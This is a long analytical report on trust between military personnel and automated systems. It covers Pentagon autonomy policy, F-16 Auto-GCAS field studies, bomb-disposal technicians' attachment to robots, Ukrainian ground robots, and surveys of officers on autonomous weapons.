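The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition. According to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. The article shows that human control then depends heavily on how units use a weapon. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as one that an operator supervises, with the ability to intervene, which is close to level 6 on Sheridan's scale. But the company's chief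 executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack, which is level 5. The operator's role depends on a setting and a procedure, and a commander under pressure might want to change both.

In another example from the article, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes before the launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The operator chose the formation, but it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to it. An operator who doesn't know how the software will handle that case has not really decided what to attack.

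The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. That deadline passed in September at the latest, but it appears that no new version had been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the available guide.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" replacing systems in which people initiate the action. It also warns of moral and legal dilemmas in relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If this shift happens, operators will do more monitoring, the work in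 which complacency and loss of skill are best documented, so their training will matter more.

Some members of Congress want more specific rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on a bill that defines human judgment as operator supervision, the ability to intervene or stop the weapon, manual control if something fails, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system chose targets. A House plan, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends or influences decisions to use force. That would cover software that only labels or proposes targets, which determined most outcomes in the hypothetical air defence battery before the operator touched the firing button.

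The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI call for training, real-time monitoring and user feedback to support soldiers' trust. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after it entered service. Without monitoring, a crew may be the first to find out that a system has become less reliable. The office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

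The Pentagon is also changing who operates these machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo about a planned command for drones and other autonomous systems. The memo set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on career fields for robotics. Soldiers who work with robots for years would have time to learn the machines' weaknesses, unlike the platoon at Fort Carson.

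## Field studies of pilots who fly with automatic ground collision avoidance

Since 2014, F-16 pilots have flown with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control for a few seconds when the jet is about to hit the ground, then returns it to the pilot. The US Air Force later put the system on the F-35. Researchers questioned test pilots before the system entered service and squadron pilots soon afterwards, so their studies cover its use on ordinary missions.

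### How pilot and machine divide the work

Auto-GCAS guards against accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Warrior Maven's *AF collision avoidance saves fighter pilots* quotes Lieutenant General Arnold Bunch blaming such collisions for the "vast majority" of aircraft losses. Some happen when pilots are overloaded or lose track of where they are at low level, and others when pilots black out in a hard turn.

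Earlier systems sounded a warning. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that this was not enough because warnings are prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot can't respond to them, and a disoriented pilot may misread them or make the wrong manoeuvre.

Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and calculates how much time remains before even a hard pull-up would fail. When that time falls to 1.5 seconds, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G (the pilot feels five times their normal weight) and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

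The pilot does all the flying until Auto-GCAS takes over. The takeover is level 7 on Sheridan's scale because the computer acts without the pilot's approval. It is a forced handoff, which Vogl and colleagues recommend only for emergencies. F-16 pilots can also hand over control voluntarily by pressing a button. Jedick's *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* describes a flight in which the pilot rolled inverted at about 20,000 feet, entered a 30-degree dive and pressed the button, and the computer immediately took command. Auto-GCAS helps pilots who don't know they are in trouble and so wouldn't press the button.

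The designers required the system to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, not to impede the mission and to avoid collisions, in that order of priority. Putting collisions last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and it can't prevent collisions while it is off. Suppose one version could prevent 98 per cent of collisions but takes over so often that half the pilots switch it off. It would prevent 49 per cent, while a less intrusive version that could prevent 90 per cent would still do so if everyone left it on.

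### Why the system acts so late

The designers had to find out how late the system must take over for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up at their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues call the result a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer object to a takeover and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. Earlier efforts had used height instead of time.

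An invented dive shows why time works better. An F-16 descends at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 490 knots), losing 125 metres of height every second. Suppose that rolling upright and building up to 5 G takes one second. During the pull-up, one G supports the aircraft's weight and about four bend its path upwards, so it loses roughly another

v²(1 − cos θ) / 4g = 250² × 0.134 / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 213 metres.

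The recovery must begin at least 338 metres above the ground. A margin of 1.5 seconds adds 188 metres, so the system takes over at 526 metres. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the recovery alone would need about 1,010 metres. A fixed takeover height that protected pilots in steep dives would interrupt every low-level flight.

The table shows what happens in the 30-degree dive with other margins. It assumes that the times at which alert pilots start their own recovery are normally distributed, with a mean of 3 seconds before the last possible moment and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. It also assumes that in 5 of every 100,000 dives, the pilot is unconscious or disoriented and does not recover.

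| Margin | Height at takeover | Height to spare at the bottom | Unneeded takeovers per 100,000 dives | Needed takeovers per 100,000 dives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 463 m | 125 m | Fewer than 1 | 5 |
| 1.5 seconds | 526 m | 188 m | 9 | 5 |
| 2.0 seconds | 588 m | 250 m | 620 | 5 |
| 2.5 seconds | 651 m | 313 m | 10,600 | 5 |

Lengthening the margin from 1.5 to 2 seconds causes about seventy times as many unneeded takeovers, which then make up more than 99 per cent of the total. Shortening the margin to 1 second almost eliminates unneeded takeovers, but an error of 125 metres in the map or the predicted path would use up all the spare height. Real pilots' behaviour is less regular than a normal distribution, so the true rates will differ, but a late takeover will still interrupt fewer pilots than an early one.

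Because the software waits until an alert pilot would almost always have pulled up, it also does not have to judge the pilot's state of mind. Systems that react to signs of overload must infer it, and *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns that an abrupt takeover based on inferred overload may undermine pilots' later reliance on the system. But a system that always waits for lengthy confirmation would be of little use when a pilot suddenly blacks out.

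### What the test pilots said

From 2012 to 2014, Nhut Ho, a professor of mechanical engineering at California State University, Northridge, led a study with NASA and the Air Force Flight Test Center on trust in Auto-GCAS. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports on the study's 15 test pilots, who had worked with the system for a median of 2.5 years. The researchers surveyed the pilots online, interviewed them, watched test missions, and joined them at conferences and meals.

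The lack of false alarms did most to build the pilots' trust. They said the system did not act sooner than they would have. It also helped that they had seen it work and that it flew a manoeuvre they knew from training. Most strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers behind it, and pilots said this had raised their trust in the system before they flew with it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot, rather than a manager or engineer, presented it. Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers, also credit the close fit between the engineers' culture and that of the test pilots. But the two papers come from the same project, so they are not independent evidence.

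Eleven pilots marked their initial and final trust on a graph against the system's capability, where a diagonal line showed perfect calibration. They tended to start below the line and end close to it, though still slightly below. Koltai and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as healthy scepticism, which test pilots learn in training. But the pilots rated the capability themselves, so the graph compares their trust with their own opinion of the system. A pilot who overrated the system and trusted it accordingly would also be on the line. The pilots also had to recall their initial trust after years of working with the system.

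Some of the pilots' reasons for distrust had little to do with how the system performed. Slides published by ASASI, a society of air safety investigators, describe "fierce resistance" to it among pilots. Koltai and colleagues found that some decision makers still believed that good pilots don't crash. Several of the test pilots thought Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but said they didn't need it themselves. Such a pilot has little reason to leave the system on, although even an excellent pilot can black out. To win funding and acceptance, supporters marketed Auto-GCAS as an improvement in combat as well as safety.

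Rumours also damaged trust in the system. One, after a crash, was that the system didn't work, but the aircraft that crashed did not carry it. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system with a similar name. According to Dolan, Lyons later studied the pull-down effect because the Air Force would have to allow for similar spillovers when it introduces new technology.

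The study also found signs of possible overtrust. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they fly, and one said he already felt more comfortable flying lower. The head-up display shows two arrowheads, called chevrons, that move together and meet at the moment of takeover. They let pilots anticipate a takeover and recover by themselves first, but pilots could also use them to judge how much closer to the ground they could go. Pilots in developmental testing typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those in operational testing wanted them on.

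In the invented dive, if the chevrons led pilots to recover 0.4 seconds later on average, unneeded takeovers would rise from 9 to about 300 per 100,000 dives. The pilots would probably blame the system for interfering more, although its settings had not changed. Flying lower would not necessarily cancel out the lives saved. If the system really prevented 98 per cent of collisions, pilots would have to get into fifty times as many dangerous situations for as many to die as without it. But the habit of flying lower would be dangerous in an aircraft without Auto-GCAS.

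The pilots also guessed that younger pilots, and pilots from countries with centralised control of aircraft or more conformist cultures, would accept the system more readily. All 15 were born in the United States, so their views on pilots from other countries are second-hand. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who had helped develop the system might view it too favourably.

### Pilots in operational squadrons

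Squadron pilots had not helped to build Auto-GCAS, so their views are a better test. Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, taken shortly after the system entered service. Under this model, people use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), a journal article based on a survey of the same size, found that perceived usefulness was strongly related to use, and that ease of use was only moderately related to perceived usefulness.

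This makes sense for a machine that works in the background and needs almost no operation. It also suggests that pilots who think only their colleagues need Auto-GCAS are the most likely to switch it off. But the survey cannot show whether pilots' opinions of the system shape their use of it or the reverse, since pilots who leave it on may come to think it useful because they hear of saves.

In one survey of 142 operational pilots, only about 12 per cent reported that the system had ever activated for them. The rest had to base their trust on training, reputation and the absence of unwanted takeovers. That is a weak basis for learned trust, because months without a takeover show that the system doesn't interfere but not that it will act when needed. A pilot would see the same record if the system had been wrongly disabled.

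Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a plan by Ho's team to follow operational pilots for four years. Such a study could show whether trust changes as saves accumulate and whether pilots start to fly lower. It would need to compare flight data with the questionnaires, because pilots may not notice or admit that they now pull up later.

### The save record

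The first credited save took place in Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), the slides that describe the pilots' resistance, lists four confirmed saves. The Air Force cleared the slides for release in May 2017, so the count covers less than three years of service and is a minimum for any later total. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one save every two and a half years to nearly four a year.

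These saves are stronger evidence than the near misses in the Munich helicopter trials, because the software acted when the pilot had at most about 1.5 seconds left to do so. Probably few of those pilots would have recovered in time on their own. Estimating how often the system fails would require knowing not only the number of saves but also how many equipped aircraft hit the ground with the system switched on.

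The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the collisions in the historical record. The system may not prevent the same share of future collisions, especially if pilots change how they fly. The figure also applies only to aircraft with the system installed and switched on. Warrior Maven describes it as installed on "digital" F-16s, those with digital flight controls, which excludes older jets.

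Another weakness of automation that crews must choose to use is that disoriented crews, who need help most, may not realise they should ask for it. The ASASI slides cite the crash of a Black Hawk helicopter that killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen, and raise the question of why crews are reluctant to use automation. Once switched on, Auto-GCAS does not depend on the crew realising that they need help.

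### How far this trust carries

Pilots came to accept Auto-GCAS taking over their controls partly because it only keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground, which every pilot wants on every mission. Developers could also test it thoroughly, because terrain doesn't move and they could check each prediction against it. Pilots heard about the crashes it had prevented, and they could still switch it off. Most of the test pilots said they would be comfortable with automation at level 7, but they were answering about Auto-GCAS, so their answer is weak evidence of whether they would let software choose a manoeuvre in a dogfight.

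A similar system for collisions between aircraft, which was in development when Koltai and colleagues wrote, is harder to design because another aircraft can turn after the software has predicted its path. If it pulls 5 G, it can be about 55 metres from the predicted position after 1.5 seconds. Designers must either allow a wider margin, which causes more unneeded takeovers in close formation, or accept more missed threats.

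Designers of other machines could use parts of this method by letting users set the threshold for intervention through tests, putting non-interference ahead of performance, and choosing manoeuvres that crews already know. Missile-evasion software could use all three, though an enemy might learn to trigger it or exploit its standard manoeuvre.

Late takeover makes Auto-GCAS tolerable, but it would not be enough for a system that chooses targets. An unneeded pull-up wastes a few seconds and perhaps spoils an attack, but an unneeded shot can kill an allied crew. An air defence computer could wait until the last moment at which an interception is still possible, which would give the operator more time to identify the track, but the delay itself would not correct a wrong label. A pilot who hasn't pulled up with 1.5 seconds left almost certainly needs help, whereas an aircraft that hasn't identified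 itself by the last moment may have a broken transponder.

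## Interviews with soldiers who work with ground robots

Bomb-disposal technicians use their robots routinely, whereas F-16 pilots may fly for years without seeing Auto-GCAS act. When a robot breaks down, a technician may have to walk up to the bomb instead. Most of the evidence on how the technicians regard their robots comes from interviews and press reports.

### How a bomb-disposal team divides the work

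*The Quiet Professional*, Julie Carpenter's 2013 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, describes US military explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) teams of three to eight people. The leader decides how to make an explosive device safe, but the other members are expected to speak up during the mission, which is unusual in a military unit. One member drives the robot by radio from a distance and watches through its cameras. The robot can inspect the device, move it, pull it apart or place a charge beside it. If it can't finish the job, the team leader may have to put on a protective suit and walk to the device.

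The robot approaches the bomb first because insurgents may be watching. They can detonate the bomb remotely once someone is close, or plant it to draw technicians into a sniper's range. Even if the robot fails to disarm the bomb, it can make the team leader's approach safer by first showing the device on camera. Homemade bombs caused more than 70 per cent of American combat casualties in Iraq in 2007, which helps explain why the robots spread so quickly. *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009) reports that US forces had no ground robots in Iraq at the invasion in 2003 and about 12,000 by the end of 2008.

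These robots decide very little for themselves, and some technicians want to keep it that way. A technician Carpenter calls Omar (she changed all the names) recalled telling engineers that a robot that had flipped over should not right itself until he told it to. An unexpected movement next to a bomb could be fatal. He accepted automatic functions as long as he started them. Similarly, the Army aviators did better when they chose their own handoffs.

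### What the technicians told Carpenter

Carpenter interviewed 23 current and former explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) personnel, 22 men and one woman, who averaged 34 years of age and 13 years of service. Fifteen came from the Army, five from the Air Force, two from the Navy and one from the Marine Corps. She recruited them in 2011, mostly through social media and earlier participants. After a short questionnaire, she asked how they and the robot shared tasks and how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. She also asked for a memorable story and had them define a robot, once in writing and again at the end of the interview.

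All of the interviewees defined a robot as some kind of tool, device or machine, yet many also talked about their robots as if they were alive. Brady, an Army sergeant, called his robot Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled explosives apart. Wade had a robot called Fido, and a colleague named Edison called his robot Ed. Connor's team often slept in their truck with the robot in the centre aisle, and the youngest of them named it Danielle so that he would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team replaced it. They voted on names, often choosing those of film stars or musicians.

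Losing a robot brought mixed feelings. Jed, a Navy senior chief, said he was angry that someone had blown up his robot, a little sad because it had "given its life to save you", and glad that the bomb had not hit the team. He was angry partly because losing the robot brought him a step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. Ben, of the Air Force, felt a sense of loss, though nowhere near what he would feel for a wounded friend. He also said that a sign with a friend's name above the words "Why did you kill me?" appeared at the friend's base the day after the friend lost a robot.

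Carpenter calls this combination of attitudes the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. Operators know the robot is a machine, but it does a person's job, moves as they direct it and sometimes seems like an extension of their own body. Some said they could tell who was driving a robot from the way it moved. A soldier who trusts a robot may therefore be trusting the driver's skill as much as the machine.

The operators noticed their robots' faults despite their affection for them. Aaron, an Army staff sergeant, said that if his team felt anything towards their robots it was anger and frustration, because the radio link often failed and a robot would occasionally start spinning in circles for no reason he could see. Sarah said she would lose the picture for two or three seconds and no longer know which way the robot was facing. Mino had little confidence in his robot because its batteries died or it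 swerved into walls. Magnuson reports in *Fearless warriors* that five EOD specialists back from Iraq were similarly frank with manufacturers. In terms of Lee and See's grounds for trust, these operators had plenty of evidence about the robot's performance and no doubt about its purpose, but often couldn't tell why it had failed.

Others worried about relying on robots too much, because teams that always send the robot get less practice at solving problems without it. Simon, a Marine with a long career, insisted that operators have to know a robot's limits and can learn them only through training.

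Carpenter also asked whether danger to the robot had affected their decisions, and reports that it had not. Brady, however, answered, "Um, yes and no." He said he would always send the robot before a person, and because the team had spares, he wouldn't miss a particular one. But each robot had its quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and after four months with one he didn't want to learn another. That preference for a familiar tool could still affect a decision if the alternative to risking the robot seemed only slightly dangerous for a person.

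Carpenter looked for patterns in a small group and did not try to measure how common they were. The participants volunteered for a study of working with robots, which may have attracted people with strong feelings about the machines. They also described decisions from memory, and few technicians would want to tell a researcher that they had put a comrade in danger for a robot.

### Stories from Iraq and Afghanistan

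The best-known stories about soldiers and their robots come from journalists. Joel Garreau's 2007 Washington Post article *Bots on The Ground* includes the memories of Ted Bogosh, a Marine master sergeant who had run the robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad. One day a technician who had named a robot Scooby-Doo brought Bogosh its remains in a small box. The technician wanted that robot back rather than a new one.

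*Soldiers bond with battlefield robots*, a Reuters report by Rothstein, gives another version. Colin Angle, chief executive of the robot maker iRobot, told a technology conference that a group of soldiers had grieved for a robot called Scooby Doo, which a bomb had destroyed after 35 successful missions. According to Angle, a soldier had asked the repair technicians to fix it "because he saved my life". The two versions agree on the name and the request, so they are probably based on a real event, although Angle's story flattered his product and Bogosh was recalling a conversation.

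The technician could have wanted the same robot back for practical rather than sentimental reasons, since, as Brady said, every robot handles differently. However, the repair shop might not have been able to return it. The U.S. Army's *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives* quotes a staff member who said the shop could rebuild a robot from little more than its serial plate, using parts from other machines. The technician might then have got back a robot with Scooby-Doo's serial number but entirely different quirks.

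Other accounts describe ceremonies. *Strange Horizons*, a speculative fiction magazine, summarises the Post's report that troops had nominated bomb-disposal robots for medals and promoted one to staff sergeant. *The Hurt Blocker* (Macmillan, 2010) describes a robot that soldiers had named Gordon. In 2007 a bomb exploded about ten feet from Gordon while it was searching an intersection, and the robot came home in a box with an account of its last days by a soldier who had worked with it. Macmillan writes that troops sent back many other robots draped in American flags and with letters. Some of the service members quoted in Schroeder's *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* also described funerals, while others considered their robots a nuisance.

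Physical evidence supports part of this. *Soldiers can get emotionally attached to robots*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports that the remains of PackBot number 129 were on display in iRobot's corporate museum, and the letter about Gordon was written by someone who knew the robot. Such evidence can prove that a bomb destroyed a robot or that a soldier wrote about it, but not what he felt while writing. A mock promotion may express real gratitude, but it also gives a tired platoon something to laugh about. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) opens with a roadside bomb in Iraq, after which a team leader who has lost his robot is relieved that he doesn't have to write to its mother.

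The story most relevant to decisions is also one of the least well supported. Mark Tilden, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, built a five-foot-long robot, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared mines by stepping on them. According to Garreau, in a test at Yuma, Arizona, the robot lost a leg to each mine until it was dragging itself forward on its one remaining leg. Tilden was delighted, but the Army colonel in charge stopped the test and called it inhumane.

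Tilden is the only witness in the account, and the colonel is unnamed. New Atlas' *The inhumane treatment of robots* (2007) repeated the story three days later but took it from the Post, so it is not independent confirmation. Even if every detail is right, the colonel only cut short a demonstration and didn't have to choose between damaging the robot and risking a soldier's legs.

### Whether attachment changes decisions

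In *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a University of Washington news article, Armstrong quotes Carpenter's concern that soldiers might hesitate to use a robot they felt strongly about. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," Carpenter said. This is a prediction, since her interviewees had told her the opposite about themselves. It applies mainly to future robots that look and move more like people or animals, as the EOD robots of the time looked like small tracked vehicles with an arm.

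Attachment could also lead soldiers to take risks to recover a robot. The soldier in Wood's example did so under machine-gun fire. But technicians often have good reasons to fetch a robot. It may have lost its radio link or become tangled in the tubing that sets off a charge, and the team will need it for the next bomb. Let q be the chance that a soldier dies fetching the robot, p the chance of dying on a walk to a bomb in the suit, and n the number of such walks the team would have to make before a replacement arrived. If lives are all that matters, fetching the robot is worth the risk when

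q < np.

Suppose a replacement takes a week, and the team would make five walks in that time, each with a 1 in 500 chance of death. Recovering the robot then justifies a risk of death of up to 1 in 100. Fetching it from a quiet road at a risk of 1 in 1,000 is within that limit, but running through machine-gun fire at a risk of 1 in 20 is not. If the team has a spare robot in the truck, no risk is justified unless the enemy could use the lost one. Researchers could test for attachment by comparing teams with and without spares. If teams with spares took the same risks to recover a robot, their need for it could not explain their behaviour.

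Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The story of the soldier under fire does not answer the question, because it leaves out whether his team had another robot and what they faced next. Accounts like it also spread because they are striking, whereas a journalist would have little reason to write about a team that calmly left a burning robot on the road.

A sceptic can reply that naming a robot is ordinary soldier humour. People name cars, boats, rifles and tanks, and Carpenter cites a 2007 study in which just over two-thirds of participants had named their robot vacuum cleaner. Her interviewees usually presented the names as jokes. Jed remembered a young, prank-loving team that named its robots and an older team where the subject never came up. On this view, a robot's name is better evidence of the crew's age and boredom than of how the crew will behave near a bomb.

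Carpenter's evidence supports much of this view, with one reservation. She noticed that the participants described robots in human terms, but not their other everyday tools. Jed said a robot isn't a hammer or a wrench, because it moves around, seemingly on its own, and does what you don't want to do. But the interviews were about robots, so the participants had little reason to talk about other tools. People can also joke about something and care about it, as Ben did.

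Laboratory experiments show that people can hesitate to harm a robot, at least when hesitating has no consequences. In *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to strike a small robotic toy. Those with high empathic concern, a tendency to feel for others in trouble, hesitated longer, and this link was stronger when the robot was introduced with a story. EOD robots acquire stories quickly because each one builds up a record of bombs disarmed.

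A robot's appearance also affects how people treat it. Carpenter cites an experiment she co-authored in which people praised very humanlike robots more, and punished them less, than machinelike ones. *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (Nijssen, Müller and colleagues, 2019) is closer to the military choice. Participants read dilemmas in which sacrificing one individual would save a group of humans, and they were less willing to sacrifice a robot the more it seemed to have feelings.

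None of these experiments put the participants or their friends in danger. Hitting a toy has no purpose beyond the experiment, whereas sending a robot to a bomb protects the person who sends it, and that may easily outweigh a moment of pity. Technicians also train for this decision and make it many times. The results are therefore more useful for designing future machines than for explaining the choices of Carpenter's interviewees. An army that buys four-legged robots would be wise to check whether operators send them into danger as readily as tracked ones.

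### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers use ground robots for much more than bomb disposal. Small aerial drones watch and attack the routes behind the front, which makes it very dangerous to drive a truck or carry a stretcher there. Crews therefore send robots forward with ammunition, food and water, and use some to bring back the wounded. Others lay mines or carry machine guns and explosives.

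In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with ground robots and aerial drones and no infantry. In July 2025 the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. Both brigades compete for recruits and donations, and their statements describe successes but give little information about how many robots failed. Soldiers waiting for ammunition need that information.

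Evacuation is the most severe test of trust, because the passenger can neither steer the robot nor take over its task. In November 2025 Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion described the rescue of a soldier who had spent 33 days cut off with a tourniquet on his leg. Several attempts failed before an armoured robot reached him, and it carried him out even though a mine had damaged one of its wheels. His decision to climb in is weak evidence of trust, since he had almost no other way to survive. Testimony from evacuated soldiers also leaves out those whose robot never arrived or broke down under fire.

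The interests of the casualty and the unit can also differ. Suppose that a wounded soldier has an 85 per cent chance of surviving if four comrades carry him and a 70 per cent chance if a robot does, and that each bearer has a 5 per cent chance of dying on the way. The expected number of deaths is 0.15 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.35 with the stretcher party and 0.30 with the robot. A commander who wants to save the most lives should send the robot, although it doubles the casualty's own risk of death. The casualty may therefore not want to get in, even if he judges the robot's reliability correctly.

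## Surveys of what service members say they would trust

Survey respondents can freely say they would not trust a machine, unlike a wounded soldier whose only way out is a rescue robot. But they also lose nothing if they misjudge the machine.

Asking "Would you trust an autonomous drone?" produces poor data because each respondent imagines a different drone. In a survey experiment, the researcher describes the system and varies the description at random. A conjoint experiment varies many features at once, so one officer may read about a precise drone that collects intelligence under human control, and another about a less precise one that attacks by itself. Because the features are assigned at random, descriptions with full autonomy resemble those without it, on average, in every other respect. The effect of full autonomy is then the average rating of fully autonomous systems minus the average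 rating of systems with a baseline level of autonomy, such as shared control.

### Senior American officers

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports a conjoint experiment he ran in October 2023 with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and the services will draw their generals and admirals from officers like these. In a summary for West Point's Modern War Institute, he reports nearly 100 good responses, with more than 800 ratings, and says the sample does not represent the Army or the Navy.

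Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that US Army forces use in a large war against an equally strong opponent. The descriptions varied in nine features: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed, the number of soldiers saved, its contribution to the mission, who regulated it and which other country had adopted it. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

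| Feature | Baseline | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths | 0 to 2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

These effects are differences between average ratings, though Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. On the original five-point scale, the civilian death toll lowered trust by about 1.2 points and full autonomy by less than 0.4. When the system carried out strikes, full autonomy lowered trust by about another 0.12 on the converted scale. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent from any strike system with no accountable human.

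The officers were less hostile to autonomy than these effects might suggest. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, above the midpoint of the scale, while systems with the most civilian deaths averaged 0.47. The platform made no clear difference, nor did the news that China or Russia had adopted the same technology. With so few officers, most averages have a margin of error of about 0.03, so the experiment could have missed small effects.

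Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read about a technology that the Army uses in battle, and the summary for the Modern War Institute describes the survey as a study of trust on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors. That is a reasonable guess, but an officer who trusts a drone to find tanks may not trust software to predict how a nuclear power will respond.

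In November 2023 Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a less accurate system if it contributed a lot to the mission. This matters for fratricide, because a system that often misidentifies targets may still help win battles.

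### Australian and Korean surveys

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Nearly all were between 18 and 24. Galliott and Wyatt asked them how willing they would be to deploy in a team with robots at each of four levels of independence.

When a human operator controlled every function, only 3.3 per cent of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. The figure rose to 6 per cent when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions to use force within a set area, only 51.7 per cent were willing or somewhat willing. Opposition was greatest when the robot could use force independently.

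Galliott and Wyatt say that a majority refused to deploy with this last robot, but their figures don't support this. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 48.2 per cent in the Army, 50 per cent in the Air Force and 41.9 per cent in the Navy, or about 47 per cent overall when weighted by group size. Galliott and Wyatt may have counted undecided cadets as opponents, as they do when they report that almost 52 per cent of Army cadets were uncomfortable with the third robot. Without the undecided, that figure is about 35 per cent.

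More than 86 per cent of the cadets rated the accuracy of targeting as an important risk, and 83 per cent said the same of safety. Loss of human control came next, at 75.5 per cent, while 59.4 per cent rated unclear accountability as important. Between 83 and 89 per cent considered it important that robots could reduce harm to their own forces, allies and civilians, but only 26.5 per cent considered lower costs important.

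The answers suggest that most cadets wanted a person to decide on the use of force and were content to let the robot do other work. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) also analyse whether the cadets would rather oversee a robot or carry out a mission themselves. In further questions, Galliott and Wyatt asked about design features such as confirmation that the robot had interpreted a command correctly and a display of its confidence in its decisions. These features would help a person give the robot orders and check its response.

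Some of the reluctance may come from the word "robot". Galliott and Wyatt point out that the descriptions of the less autonomous robots fit equipment already in service, such as remotely operated gun turrets, and they doubt that the cadets would refuse to deploy with those. Each cadet also rated all four robots, so some may have adjusted their answers to match the obvious increase in autonomy.

Researchers have also surveyed Korean soldiers about AI. Lushenko calls both the Australian and the Korean work more descriptive than experimental, and says that neither deals specifically with trust in working alongside a machine. Descriptive surveys provide only weak evidence about which feature of a machine produced an opinion. The two armies also face different threats and recruit differently, so a difference between their soldiers' answers would not isolate the effect of national culture.

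### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people a task as well as asking for their opinions. They recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and trained, and others as still undergoing testing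 and training.

Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index of AI background. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
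| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
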